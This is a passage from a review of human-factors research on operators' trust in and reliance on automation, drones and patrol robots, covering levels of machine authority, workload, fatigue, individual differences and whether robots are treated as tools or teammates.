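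Ranes and colleagues also found that delegation (coefficient 0.309) contributed more to reliance than compliance did (0.193). They take this as a sign that operators keep automation running longer when they have chosen it themselves. The difference of 0.116 is about 1.75 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Timing is also a simpler explanation. An aviator who delegates a job at the start of a five-minute trial can leave the automation on throughout, whereas a prompt appears only after performance has dropped, when less of the trial remains.

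### How much should the drones decide?

Whereas the aviators in the Army study chose how much to hand over, Rebensky and colleagues fixed the division of work and measured its effects. Each participant worked with four simulated drones that looked for soldiers along several routes. The participant had to make sure every soldier was correctly marked as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a route without enemies for a convoy. The drones' detection and labelling were each about 92 per cent reliable.

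The researchers analysed data from 41 people, each of whom flew a five-minute mission under all four of these conditions:

| Condition | What the drones did | Targets correct | Distress | Workload | Wrong route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Found targets | 84.3% | 10.1 | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | Found targets and suggested a label | 85.0% | 10.6 | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | Found targets and preselected a label for the participant to confirm | 89.1% | 7.4 | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
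| Veto | Found and labelled targets, leaving the participant free to change the label | 88.5% | 8.0 | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

Performance was better, and distress and workload were lower, under consent and veto than under manual and advice. Differences within each pair were not significant. A suggestion alone saved people little work because they still had to study the picture and select a label. One participant said that the advice condition still felt like manual work.

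Trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers also counted how often participants took their own photographs, as a sign that they doubted the drones. Participants did this most often in the advice condition, but the combined test of trust and photographs just missed statistical significance.

One would expect well-calibrated participants to keep their trust stable. The researchers had told everyone that the drones would be right about 90 per cent of the time, and this stayed roughly true even when the drones' authority changed. However, the researchers had removed six people whose trust ratings or number of photographs were far from the average. This made the data tidier but left out some of the people whose trust was most unusual.

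Participants left more wrong labels uncorrected as the drones' authority increased, and most of all under veto, where workload was lowest. This doesn't fit well with the attention account, which implies that a lighter workload should reduce over-reliance. But the veto condition also removed a prompt to check. Under consent, participants had to open each item to confirm it and so saw the picture, whereas under veto they had to decide to return to an item the drones had marked as solved. People may have attention to spare and still not use it for checking if the task doesn't require them to.

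Rebensky and colleagues recommend that drones find targets but that a person consent to each identification. Participants in the veto condition failed to correct some wrong labels, which supports this recommendation. The choice of route adds little support, because a difference of a few people out of 41 is too small to rank the conditions.

### Does a lighter load create trust?

If trust and workload both respond to automation, one might affect the other. An operator under strain could blame the machine, or one who distrusts it could wear themselves out checking it. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) tested for such a link in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*. Their 24 participants steered a robot arm in another room along a curved path while tapping a rhythm from memory.

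A computer blended each person's commands with the robot's own:

position command = γ × robot's command + (1 − γ) × person's command

The parameter γ ranged from 0, where the person had complete control, to 1, where the robot did. The researchers compared a low setting of 0.2 with a high one of 0.8. At the high setting, participants rated their workload lower and their trust higher, and the average tracking error fell from about 2.2 to 0.8 centimetres.

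Pan and colleagues had predicted that the relation between workload and trust would depend on how much control the robot had, but the data did not support this. When the robot had more control, people who reported more workload tended to report less trust, while trust hardly varied with workload when the robot had less control. However, the difference between the two patterns was not significant. A study of 24 people cannot rule out a weak link. The researchers lean towards the view that the robot's autonomy affects workload and trust separately.

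The robot's good performance could explain both effects. It followed the path very accurately, so giving it more control made the task easier and made the robot look competent. Trust was lower where tracking errors were larger, with a correlation of −0.56, but that figure pools the two settings. Since the high setting produced both smaller errors and more trust, some correlation would appear even if errors and trust were unrelated within each setting. An inaccurate robot would provide a better test, because giving it more control might reduce the person's work while making the result worse.

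The participants' lower ratings of workload are also hard to interpret. If their minds had been less occupied, they should have tapped the rhythm more accurately, and their pupils should have shown less sign of effort. Neither measure changed significantly. Measures of workload often disagree. Matthews reports a study of 151 people operating a simulated ground robot, in which measures from the heart, brain and eyes were mostly unrelated to each other, and none had a correlation above 0.2 with rated workload. Like "trust", "workload" covers several things, and automation may lighten one of them without affecting the others.

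### Overloaded and tired drone operators

None of the trials described so far lasted more than a few minutes. Wohleber, Lin, Matthews and their colleagues ran much longer sessions with a simulation in which one person supervises four drones. As the drones pass their targets, images enter a queue. In one task, the operator counts green diamonds on a map covered with other shapes. In the other, the operator distinguishes enemy tanks from slightly different friendly ones and authorises or refuses a strike. The automation recommends an answer each time, and the operator has to confirm or change it before time runs out.

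In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) deliberately gave operators too much work. According to Wohleber and colleagues, overload tended to make operators less accurate and lead them to neglect images and follow the automation's recommendations less. The Army aviators, by contrast, followed their prompts more when they were busy.

Matthews gives further figures from this research programme, based on an hour-long session with 101 students who had trained for about 30 minutes. Under high load, the more distressed students were less accurate, with correlations of −0.33 for the diamonds and −0.41 for the tanks. Students with low engagement neglected more images. But none of the three states measured predicted how much students relied on the automation. Judging by which correlations reached significance, the high-load group had about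 50 students, so the study could have missed a weak relation.

Wohleber and colleagues instead gave 131 students too little to do. The session lasted two hours, with about two events a minute, to cause fatigue through monotony. The automation's recommendations were right 86.7 per cent of the time for some students and 60 per cent for the rest. The researchers divided the session into eight 15-minute blocks and measured how often students confirmed a recommendation in each.

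On the tank task, students depended on the automation less as time passed. They also became less accurate, especially when the automation was poor. Wohleber and colleagues had expected the students to depend on it more, because one theory of fatigue predicts that tired people save effort by lowering their standards and leaving more to the machine, and because fatigued drivers in simulators had been more likely to switch on automation.

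Tired operators who overrule a good machine can do worse than if they had stopped thinking altogether. Suppose an operator no longer looks closely at the tanks and overrides one recommendation in five at random. With the better automation, they would be right about 72 per cent of the time:

0.80 × 0.867 + 0.20 × 0.133 ≈ 0.72

Operators with the better automation would reach 86.7 per cent accuracy by confirming everything. Those with the poorer automation would reach only 60 per cent that way, so they had to look at the tanks to do well. This may be why their accuracy suffered more as attention faded.

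Something other than fatigue may explain why students depended on the automation less. Over two hours, they had many chances to notice its mistakes and may have learned to doubt it. Boredom is another possible reason. Brady and colleagues suggest that people prone to boredom may give themselves more to do by relying less on a machine.

The type of automation could also explain why these results differ from those of the driving and Army studies. A driver or an aviator who switches automation on has one less task to do. The students had to respond to every image whether or not they agreed with the recommendation, so relying on the automation saved them less work. When overloaded, they saved the most work by leaving images unanswered. This is a guess, but if it is right, overload increases reliance mainly when relying on the machine reduces the operator's work.

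Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016) found that distress was the most consistent predictor of operators' accuracy with several drones, but that high distress impaired performance only when the automation was unreliable. Reliable automation can apparently compensate for an operator's distress, but unreliable automation requires corrections that a distressed operator is less able to make.

### Who copes better?

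Brady and colleagues examined whether the Air Force should select different people for jobs with autonomous systems. They combined earlier experiments to calculate average correlations between people's characteristics and their performance with automation. Performance correlated most strongly with spatial ability (0.52), followed by working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time (0.43). People who reported good control over their attention also performed better (0.33).

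These correlations are substantial for research of this kind, and they make sense because someone supervising four drones has to remember which one is near its target while reading a message about another. Even so, working memory, with a correlation of 0.43, accounts for only about 18 per cent of the differences in performance.

Personality mattered less, and its effects were less consistent. Neurotic people, who are prone to anxiety and low mood, performed slightly worse with automation (−0.17). Conscientious people performed better on average (0.26), but the plausible range was 0.08 to 0.42. They were also better at monitoring (0.19) and very slightly worse at multitasking (−0.07).

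Conscientious operators may want to do the work themselves and know every detail, which helps when they have one screen to watch but becomes a weakness when there are too many tasks for one person. Brady and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lin in which more conscientious people relied less on automation under a high workload, were less accurate and missed more tasks. Yet in the combined results, conscientious people reported more trust in automation. A supervisor who selects operators for their trusting attitude might therefore end up with people who rely less on automation when the workload is high.

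Coping style predicted monitoring better than any of these personality traits. Task-focused coping correlated with better monitoring (0.34) and avoidance with worse (−0.33). Training might change how people cope, but correlations cannot show that this would improve performance. People who played more video games also did better with automation (0.30), but this too is a correlation, and Brady and colleagues consider the evidence that games improve mental abilities weak. In Lin and colleagues' 2016 study, experienced players were less stressed and relied less on an unreliable aid, which suggests that their reliance was better calibrated, whatever the cause.

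Temporary states can matter more than stable traits. In the two-hour drone study, students' feelings during the task predicted their performance, but their personalities did not. Selection tests cannot detect when a capable operator has slept badly or has been on shift for seven hours.

### Adjusting the work to the operator

Designers can respond to such changes with adaptive task allocation, in which a machine takes over tasks when the operator is busy and returns them when the load falls. Neerincx and colleagues recommend it on the basis of earlier research and two expert workshops. They cite a 2010 study by De Greef and colleagues that found significant gains in efficiency in a real command-and-control setting. Greater efficiency doesn't imply better-calibrated trust, however, because a team can work faster while accepting more of a machine's mistakes.

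The machine also needs a way to detect when the operator is overloaded. In the robot-arm experiment, people rated the two settings very differently, but a system that relied on pupil measurements would have found no difference. Asking operators for ratings adds to their workload. Neerincx and colleagues acknowledge that continuously monitoring operators' state may also conflict with their privacy.

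The Army study avoided these problems by basing its prompts on task performance, which the computer was already recording. But with this approach, help arrives only after the operator has begun to fail. Aviators followed the prompts more readily when they were busy. However, the study had no trials without prompts, so it cannot show that prompts improved performance, and the researchers' suggestion that prompts sensitive to workload may improve calibration remains untested.

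Prompts could make calibration worse. The aviators used automation about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable. Busy operators with little time to check the result may accept help from a poor machine as readily as from a good one. A prompt should therefore depend on the machine's ability as well as the operator's workload. For example, the patrol robot might offer to watch the side streets at noon, but not at dusk, when its camera is nearly useless.

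The machine also has to help with the part of the work that is overloading the operator. An operator who cannot keep up with four video feeds gains little if the machine takes over the radio. Handing a task back to the operator creates another problem. Wohleber and colleagues describe driving-simulator studies in which people were less alert when they took back control after automated driving.

Rebensky and colleagues suggest switching between advice and consent as workload rises and falls, which would give operators more help at busy times while still leaving the decision to them. Neerincx and colleagues describe another option, work agreements, in which people and machines settle beforehand how they will share information and control as conditions change. Before setting off, the patrol operator could agree that the robot will check side streets by itself whenever three drivers are calling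 at once. The operator would then decide what to delegate while they still had time to consider which streets the robot can handle.

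## When do operators treat a robot as a teammate rather than a tool?

An operator may agree beforehand that a robot will check side streets at busy times. The operator's expectations then depend on whether they see this as setting a machine's controls or dividing the work with a colleague. Suppose three drivers call at once and the robot stays in front of the convoy. An operator who considers it a tool will think the function has failed, while one who considers it a teammate may wonder whether it has noticed something more urgent ahead.

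These operators have different mental models of the same robot. Those with the tool model see it as an advanced instrument and expect it to be accurate and do what they set it to do. Those with the teammate model also expect it to share their goal, signal what it intends to do next, and help without being asked.

Thinking of a robot as a teammate or as a tool can mislead an operator. An operator who considers it a teammate may assume that it would warn them about a gunman on a roof, as a human colleague would, even though its designers built it to look only for bombs. One who considers it a tool may turn down help they need. The better model is the one that predicts what the robot will do. For a robot with many functions, an operator could think of the chemical sensor as a tool and of the robot as a teammate when it drives.

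People seem to see machines as tools by default. Lin and colleagues describe research in which people trusted robots more readily with functional analyses, such as organising work in a factory, than with social judgements. How a machine interacts with people can change this default. Users of a website that recommended music formed theories about the rules it followed, whereas voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri have humanlike personalities that affect how people understand them. A humanlike manner usually raises trust but can lower it in some settings, such as healthcare. Lin and colleagues suggest that a person may see a robot as humanlike but incompetent.

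### What makes a machine seem like a teammate?

Wynne and Lyons proposed a theory of this impression in 2018. They divide it into six components, which the patrol can illustrate:

- **Agency.** The robot seems able to decide and act for itself, for example by choosing which street to check.
- **Benevolence.** It seems to want to help the operator.
- **Interdependence.** The operator and the robot seem to need each other's work to finish the job.
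- **Relationship-building.** The robot does things that serve the relationship rather than the task, such as asking how the operator slept.
- **Rich communication.** It exchanges more with the operator than "threat" and "no threat".
- **Synchrony.** The operator and the robot seem to understand the situation in the same way.

All six components are perceptions, so an operator can see a quality in a machine that it doesn't have. A friendly script can make a robot seem benevolent even if nothing in its software represents the operator's interests. A machine can also have some components and lack others. The railway signallers' route-setting system makes its own decisions and shares the work with the signaller, but it doesn't show which route it will set next.

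Lyons and colleagues later asked people online why they saw an intelligent technology they had used as a teammate or as a tool. The six components featured prominently in the answers. But when people said what a tool would need to become a teammate, they most often named "humanness", which is not one of the six. Humanness may be what people call the six components when they occur together. It may also be something the theory has left out, in which case a robot could have all six components and still seem like a tool.

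In experiments on adding an AI system to a team, the system's perceived warmth and competence both affected how willing people were to accept it. Perceived competence was especially important for whether they used its knowledge.

### A robot that judges people

Lin and colleagues tried to prompt each mental model by changing only the reasons the patrol robot gave. They randomly assigned participants, all psychology students, to a physical group or a psychological group. For the physical group, a threat report might cite heat readings that indicated a fire. For the psychological group, it might cite the temperature of people's faces as a sign of stress. Both groups saw the same scenes and received the same verdicts.

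The researchers also varied how dangerous each scene looked. In the safest-looking streets, the buildings were new, there was one suspicious object, and about one person in three seemed angry. In the most dangerous-looking streets, windows were broken or boarded up, there might be smoke or abandoned packages, and people seemed ready to riot. Students looked at each scene for 20 seconds before the robot's message appeared. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in its assessment and how likely they were to act on its recommendation. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so the researchers averaged them into one measure of trust.

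The robot's reports usually matched how dangerous a scene looked. It reported "safe" in seven of the eight low-danger scenes, "threat" in seven of the eight high-danger scenes, and each equally often in the medium-danger scenes. The researchers chose these proportions because the students would soon have stopped trusting a robot whose reports contradicted the scenery half the time.

Whether the robot read faces and voices or chemical sensors had no main effect on students' trust. But trust was about 4 when the robot's report matched the visible danger and about 2.5 when it did not, as one would expect if students combined the report with their own estimate of the danger.

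The figure for mismatches depends on just two scenes, one for each kind of disagreement. In one, seven people stood near a bus stop in front of some offices, and nothing looked wrong. The robot told the physical group that an X-ray camera had revealed a weapon, and told the psychological group that someone's speech was agitated, although students could not hear it. Trust was low in both groups but higher in the group told about the X-ray. Students may find it easier to believe that a machine can see through bags than that it can detect hostile intent. With a single scene, though, the difference could come from the wording of the two messages.

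### Who trusts such a robot?

The type of analysis had a clearer effect on which students trusted the robot. Before the mission, the students had completed several questionnaires about robots and automation. This table gives the correlation between some of their answers and their trust during the mission:

| Belief before the mission | Physical group | Psychological group |
|---|---|---|
| Robots' psychological judgements are correct | −0.10 | 0.42 |
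| Robots' physical judgements are correct | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| I would rely on a robot partner | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Automation works perfectly or not at all | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| I dislike the idea of interacting with robots | −0.21 | −0.38 |

For the first three beliefs, the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Lin and colleagues conclude that people have attitudes to robot teammates that affect their trust in a robot when it makes humanlike judgements, but not when it acts as an instrument. Other ratings support this conclusion. In the psychological group, students who thought the robot was making psychological judgements trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.50. In the physical group, the correlation was only 0.09.

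The second row of the table does not fit this explanation well. If the physical group had been using a tool model, confidence in robots' physical judgements should have been the best predictor of that group's trust, but it predicted trust only in the other group. The two kinds of confidence may not be very distinct, since they correlated at 0.69 across all the students and so share nearly half their variation.

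A simpler explanation is that the psychological reports left more room for opinion. An X-ray image of a weapon seems conclusive whatever one thinks of robots, but few people know whether a camera can detect bad intentions from a warm face, so they may fall back on their general view of robots. This would produce much the same pattern without any teammate model. However, on a longer trust questionnaire given after the mission, only beliefs about psychological judgements still differed significantly between the groups, which favours Lin and colleagues' explanation.

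The students who expected automation to work perfectly or not at all fit the tool model better. They trusted the physical robot less, perhaps because they expect an instrument to be perfect and lose confidence at its first sign of error. In the psychological group, this belief was less strongly related to trust. People may forgive a humanlike machine more easily, but the difference between the two groups was too small to establish this.

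Fear does not seem to explain the link between attitudes and trust. In the psychological group, students who disliked social or emotional contact with robots were often more anxious during the mission, but the relations between attitudes and trust hardly changed when the researchers controlled for anxiety and perceived threat.

The experiment is a better test of trust in a robot that judges people than of trust in a robot teammate. A polygraph also looks for deception in bodily signs, but people don't treat it as a teammate. The students knew the robot only through its text messages, and it never chose a goal, offered help or took over a task. The students also received no feedback on whether its reports were right, so those who favored psychological robots never learned whether it had accused an innocent commuter.

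The groups' impressions of the robot may also have been too similar to produce a difference in trust. When students rated from 1 to 5 how far it was making psychological judgements, the psychological group averaged 3.24 and the physical group 2.81. The difference was about half a standard deviation, and even the physical group's average was close to the middle of the scale. Each student took part in only one session, so the study can't show whether the first impression lasts.

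An earlier study by Matthews and colleagues (2020) found that the type of analysis did matter. They wrote 20 short military and security scenarios in which a robot made either a physical analysis, such as detecting traces of explosives, or a psychological one, such as detecting aggression in a face. Readers trusted the physical analyses more. Every reader judged both kinds and may have rated the psychological analyses lower by comparison, whereas each student in the later simulation met only one kind of robot. The students could also compare the robot's report with the scene in front of them.

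In the 2020 study, readers with high expectations of automation trusted both kinds of analysis more, so the tool model seems to have been the common one. Negative attitudes to robots lowered trust in psychological analyses even after the researchers accounted for those expectations. Lin and colleagues did not find this specific link between negative attitudes and psychological judgements. The two studies make it fairly clear that opinions about robots affect trust in a robot that judges people, but less clear which opinions matter.

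Lin and colleagues suggest choosing operators with moderate scores on such questionnaires, to avoid those strongly inclined to trust robots too much or too little. A score should carry little weight by itself, because even a correlation of 0.42 leaves most of the differences in trust unexplained, and trust that differs from the average is not necessarily wrong. Their suggestion for training is easier to defend. Reminders that the robot is a fallible computer might help operators who readily see robots as people, and evidence of the robot's competence might help those with a low opinion of robot teammates.

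### What is the robot trying to do?

When operators treat a robot as a teammate, its intentions matter as well as its abilities, because a capable teammate may still pursue something other than the team's goal. In research on robots, "intention" often means only the objective or preference that seems to explain the robot's choices. For example, a passenger could trust the skill of an autonomous car that drives very well but distrust its priorities if it takes risks with pedestrians to arrive sooner.

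In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues tested how people use both kinds of judgement. They recruited 400 people for an online game in which a drone went to one of two places each round. Participants could let the drone choose or give up some points to take control. The first five rounds were searches for targets in different weather. Participants saw the result of each round and rated the drone's ability, its willingness to take risks and their overall trust in it.

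Some participants had a capable drone, which always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66 per cent of the time in a thunderstorm. Others had a poor one, which succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. The researchers also made some drones cautious and others fond of risk. Each drone chose the place with the higher expected utility, a measure of how much it valued each outcome multiplied by the chance of getting it. For an outcome worth *n*, the formula was:

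U(n) = (1 − e^(−αn)) ÷ α

A positive α makes a drone cautious, because each further target adds less utility than the one before. A negative α makes it risk-seeking. The researchers set α to 0.8 for cautious drones and −0.2 for risk-seeking ones.

Suppose a capable drone can find four targets for certain in clear weather, or try for six in a thunderstorm with a 66 per cent chance of success. The average number of targets found is about the same, 4 in clear weather and 3.96 in the storm.

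- For the cautious drone, the clear location has a utility of about 1.20 and the storm 0.66 × 1.24 ≈ 0.82, so it chooses the clear location.
- For the risk-taking drone, the clear location has a utility of about 6.13 and the storm 0.66 × 11.60 ≈ 7.66, so it flies into the storm.

These drones are equally skilled. An operator who sees the second one fail in the storm might think it is incompetent and stop using it even in good weather, when the problem is that it takes risks the operator wouldn't take.

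After the search, participants had to decide whether to trust the drone with two new jobs. Mapping required the same skill as the search, photographing in bad weather, but involved a different choice, between covering a wide area and covering a smaller one accurately. Fire-fighting required a new skill but involved the same choice between caution and risk. Participants no longer saw results, so they had to apply what they had learned from the search.

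People's estimates of the drone's ability and intentions were both strongly related to their overall trust. But overall trust was not enough to predict whether they would hand over a new job. They also considered their beliefs about the drone's ability and intentions, and seemed to carry each belief over to new jobs separately. One reason a general trust score can be a poor guide to reliance, as it was for the Army aviators, is that it cannot show whether an operator doubts the machine's ability or its intentions.

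The experiment does not show that participants regarded the drone as a teammate. People can infer a machine's objective and still regard it as a sophisticated tool. For example, a driver can work out that a car's navigation system gives priority to motorways without supposing that it cares where the driver is going. The experiment also measured preferences about risk rather than sincerity or loyalty. Participants were playing for points and a possible ten-dollar bonus, so bad choices put nobody in danger.

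Xie and colleagues told half of the participants that another person was making the drone's choices, although the same software made them in both groups. Participants reported significantly more trust when they believed their partner was human, but they did not always hand over more decisions.

### A friendly robot, stress and reliance

If operators think of a robot as a teammate, its support might also help them under pressure. *The Trust Project* (Rivers, Lohani and colleagues, 2016) tested this for the US Air Force by introducing 66 people to a robot in a virtual world. With half of them, the robot talked about feelings and tried to build a relationship, using a method psychologists had developed to teach emotional skills. With the rest, it only gave information, like a traditional decision aid. The conversations were similar in length and structure.

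The person and the robot then worked together on two problems. In one, they imagined an emergency landing on the moon and ranked ten items, such as food, rope and a raft, by how useful they would be for getting home. In the other, they examined pictures, messages and phone calls to identify someone who might be planning a bombing. Participants made their own ranking, discussed it with the robot, and could then revise it. The researchers measured reliance by how far participants moved their rankings towards the robot's.

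Participants who had met the friendly robot felt better able to cope with the stress of the task than those who had met the information-only robot, averaging 4.20 against 3.76. In the friendly-robot group, each increase of one standard unit in trust also went with an increase of 0.60 in reliance, while trust and reliance were unrelated in the other group. The researchers conclude that social interaction strengthens the link between trust and reliance.

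The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the two links was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and Rivers and colleagues analysed only about 40 of the 66 participants, without explaining what happened to the others. The result for coping is significant, but it concerns how well people thought they could cope, and a person might feel calmer in friendly company without making better decisions.

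The robot's advice could not help anyone make a better decision, because the software produced it by shifting the items in the participant's own ranking. The item a participant placed first, for example, appeared fourth in the robot's ranking. This kept the amount of disagreement equal for everyone, which makes it a sensible way to measure influence. But the robot's ranking used no knowledge about surviving on the moon, so participants who followed it out of trust were relying on advice that did not deserve it. A stronger link between trust and reliance improves performance only if people's trust matches what the machine can do.

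Rivers and colleagues also report that "mentalizing propensity" predicted trust. In psychology, mentalizing usually means attributing thoughts and feelings to others, but they measured only whether people believed that physiological sensors helped the robot to connect with them and support them. People who believed this trusted the robot more and moved further towards its rankings. The belief accounted for 10 per cent of the differences in trust on the moon task and 44 per cent on the bombing task. This relation is unsurprising, because believing that a robot's sensors help it to support people is already close to trusting it. The finding does not show that people trust a robot more when they believe it has a mind.

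### Does it matter what people call the machine?

People who believe that a machine has a mind may attribute agency to it, meaning the ability to plan and act, or conscious experience, such as feeling pain or fear. An operator who attributes only agency to the patrol robot will expect it to find a sensible way round a roadblock and send it to a suspicious van without hesitation. An operator who also thinks it can suffer may hesitate, which could matter in jobs where soldiers grow attached to their robots.

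When researchers described an AI system as sentient, people attributed more of a mind to it and gave it more moral consideration than when researchers described it as autonomous. The autonomous description made it seem more threatening. So giving a robot more independence may make operators wary of it rather than more willing to treat it as a colleague.

People's beliefs about a machine's mind are also easy to influence. In human teams, even a shared group name or matching pens can make members more likely to listen to a newcomer. People who watch a brief video presenting language models as companions credit the models with more mental capacities than people who watch one presenting them as machines or tools. Since the models are the same in both cases, at least some viewers must come away with a less accurate idea of what the models can do.

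*What's in a Name?* (2026) examines whether an AI system's official role as a teammate, support or tool affects people's acceptance of it by changing how much agency and conscious experience they attribute to it. It starts from the premise that the term "AI teammate" has spread faster than the evidence about it. Separating agency from experience is useful here because a label might lead people to attribute more of both, while an operator who has to delegate a task needs to know only about the system's agency.

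Seeing an AI as a teammate may improve the experience of the work more than its results. In *Cracking the Case Together*, people solved mysteries by talking with an AI system and then described how they saw it. Some saw it as a teammate or colleague and others as a tool, but this did not necessarily affect how well they solved the mysteries. People who saw a teammate felt part of a more cohesive team. A language model also rated their conversations as more collaborative and as containing more positive emotion.

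Because the participants formed these views themselves, seeing the AI as a colleague may have made them talk more warmly, or a pleasant conversation may have led them to see it as a colleague. Since performance did not change, the results could mean that designers can safely make AI partners more companionable, or that doing so isn't worth the effort. Feeling part of a team might have some value for a patrol operator with hours still to go, even if it doesn't help find more bombs. However, guarding a convoy is very different from solving a puzzle in conversation, and an operator who feels too comfortable with the robot may check it less.

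### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Researchers have debated for years whether to call machines teammates, and recent progress in AI has intensified the debate. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) collects essays on whether people should view an AI system as a tool or as a teammate. The disagreement is partly about what machines are and partly about the effects of describing them in human terms.

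Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots did not qualify as teammates. Members of a successful human team share mental models, put the group's needs before their own and trust one another. Because robots have no humanlike mental models or sense of self, Groom and Nass thought that robots might prove untrustworthy and that human teams would reject them. They recommended that people and machines compensate for each other's weaknesses instead of having a robot take a human's place on the team.

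In earlier experiments, Nass and his colleagues had found that people treat computers socially, and that techniques for making people feel like a team also work to some extent with a computer. People may therefore treat a machine as a teammate even if it does not meet the requirements. This makes the objection more serious, because an operator could give a robot the same benefit of the doubt as a trusted colleague when the robot has not earned it.

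Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team* presents a similar objection from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. He thinks it is a mistake to call an AI system a "partner" because the word makes people treat it as human. People have to consider a human partner's feelings, he argues, but with a machine only the answers matter. There is some evidence that people do consider a machine's feelings. In one study, they felt uncomfortable about giving a robot an answer that might upset it. An operator who feels this way might be slow to overrule the patrol robot after a string of false alarms, which would leave the convoy standing in the open.

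Besides the robot's answers, the operator on the patrol needs to know where the robot is about to drive, whether it has finished checking the culvert, and whether it has registered the change of route. A human driver would pass on this information without thinking about it. If calling the robot a tool leads its designers to provide nothing beyond accurate reports, the operator will have to find out the rest alone.

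Defenders of the word "teammate" also deny that a teammate has to be human. In *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion among human factors researchers, one contributor defines a teammate as a member of a mixed, interdependent team who has a particular role and works towards a common goal. The contributor quotes an article that compares machine teammates to animals and suggests that people think of them as another species. On this view, a machine can be a teammate while a person remains in charge.

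The comparison with animals is partly helpful. A search dog's handler relies on its nose, learns when it is likely to be wrong, and doesn't expect it to read a map. This is close to well-calibrated trust, and it involves more cooperation than using a metal detector. But a dog has its own interests and can be hurt, and people who work with one know this. If an operator feels the same way about a robot, the comparison brings back the problem Etzioni wants to avoid.

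Many machines qualify as teammates under the contributor's broad definition, but few or none meet Groom and Nass's requirements. The choice of definition matters little in practice unless it affects how people work. An experiment could test for such an effect by introducing a reliable and an unreliable robot as teammates to some operators and as tools to others. Calling robots teammates would be harmful if it led operators to rely on the two robots more equally.

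### Who depends on whom?

Designers can make progress without settling the dispute. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) start from interdependence, the ways people and machines depend on each other in a joint activity, and treat supporting it as the aim of design. Designers often leave this until late in a project, when the machine's abilities are fixed and they can only choose what to show on the screen.

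An interdependence analysis goes through a job step by step and works out who can do each part and who could help. For the patrol, part of it might look like this:

| Step | Who can do it | How the other can help | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect traces of explosive | Only the robot | The operator holds the convoy until the reading is complete | A sign that the sensor is still working |
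| Inspect a culvert at dusk | Both, but the robot does it poorly | The operator takes a second look | A warning that the image is too dark |
| Choose the next side street | Both | The operator passes on news from the radio | A view of the robot's choice before it turns, and a way to change it |
| Halt the convoy | Only the operator | The robot reports what it has found | A report that arrives early enough to brake |

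None of these entries requires anyone to decide whether the robot is a teammate. The last column still includes features people associate with a teammate, such as announcing a turn in advance. It leaves out others that might make the robot seem more like a colleague, such as asking how the operator slept, though that question could be justified if fatigue affected how much the robot should take over.

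The table also shows why the same robot can require different kinds of trust. The operator has no alternative to the explosive sensor and has to judge how reliable it is. At the culvert, the operator can make up for the robot's weakness if they know about it and have time.

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that a more intelligent system needs more skill in collaborating, though they admit this seems counterintuitive. A robot that chooses its own route can leave the convoy without cover for a good reason, as one did when it took a dry riverbed instead of the bridge. A metal detector that only beeps cannot surprise its user in this way. The more a robot can decide for itself, the more the operator needs to know about its plans, and the more chances it has to act on an outdated idea of the operator's plans. Johnson and Vera present this as guidance on which abilities to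 build into AI systems and how to build them, rather than as a request for one more ability.

Interdependence analysis is limited because it requires knowing what the robot and the operator can do at each step, and this changes when the light fails, the software is updated or the operator gets tired. The analysis also does not control what the operator thinks. Even if designers never use the word "teammate", an operator who hears a calm voice announce every turn may begin to feel that the robot is looking after them. Designers can counter this only with reminders of what the robot can't do, such as a statement before each patrol that it does not watch the rooftops.

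## How do operators weigh the robot's judgement against their own?

A reminder that the robot does not watch the rooftops helps the operator decide where to look, but it does not help when the operator and the robot have looked at the same thing and disagree. If the robot reports a threat from a parked van and the operator sees nothing unusual about it, the right response depends on how good the robot is at finding such threats and how good the operator is at finding them alone.

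### Comparing trust with self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators of a simulated plant tended to use automation when they trusted it more than their own ability, and to work by hand when their self-confidence was higher. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments from the same line of research. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave each of three controllers on automatic or take over by hand. While faults disturbed the plant, Lee recorded these choices and the operators' ratings of the automatic controllers and of their own skill at manual control.

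Lee then fitted a time series model, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from the values before it. In simplified form, such a model looks like this:

use of automation now = *a* × previous use + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + error

The model includes a personal bias because some people prefer automatic or manual control regardless of their ratings. Lee found that these biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation. The full model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in operators' use of the three controllers.

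The term for previous use represents inertia, which Lee and Moray found in operators' choices. As an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.6 and an operator who has been using automation 80 per cent of the time loses so much trust that their use would eventually settle at 20 per cent. Their use would fall to 56 per cent on the next trial, then to 42 and then to 33. For several trials, they would rely on the automation more than their own opinion of it justified.

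It may sometimes be sensible for operators to leave the division of work as it is, because changing it takes attention. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes later research in which people tended to choose one level of automation and stay with it. Those who switched more often usually performed worse, though people who are already struggling may also switch more.

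Operators can also stay with manual control far too long. Lee and Moray found in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992) that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances impaired their manual control, even when persisting led to a catastrophic failure. They did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. This difference suggests a bias towards one's own control, though the two situations were not equivalent. An operator whose automation stops working has to take over, while one who is struggling by hand can hope that the next adjustment will work, and can't see how the automation would cope without switching to it.

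### Does a harder task change the choice?

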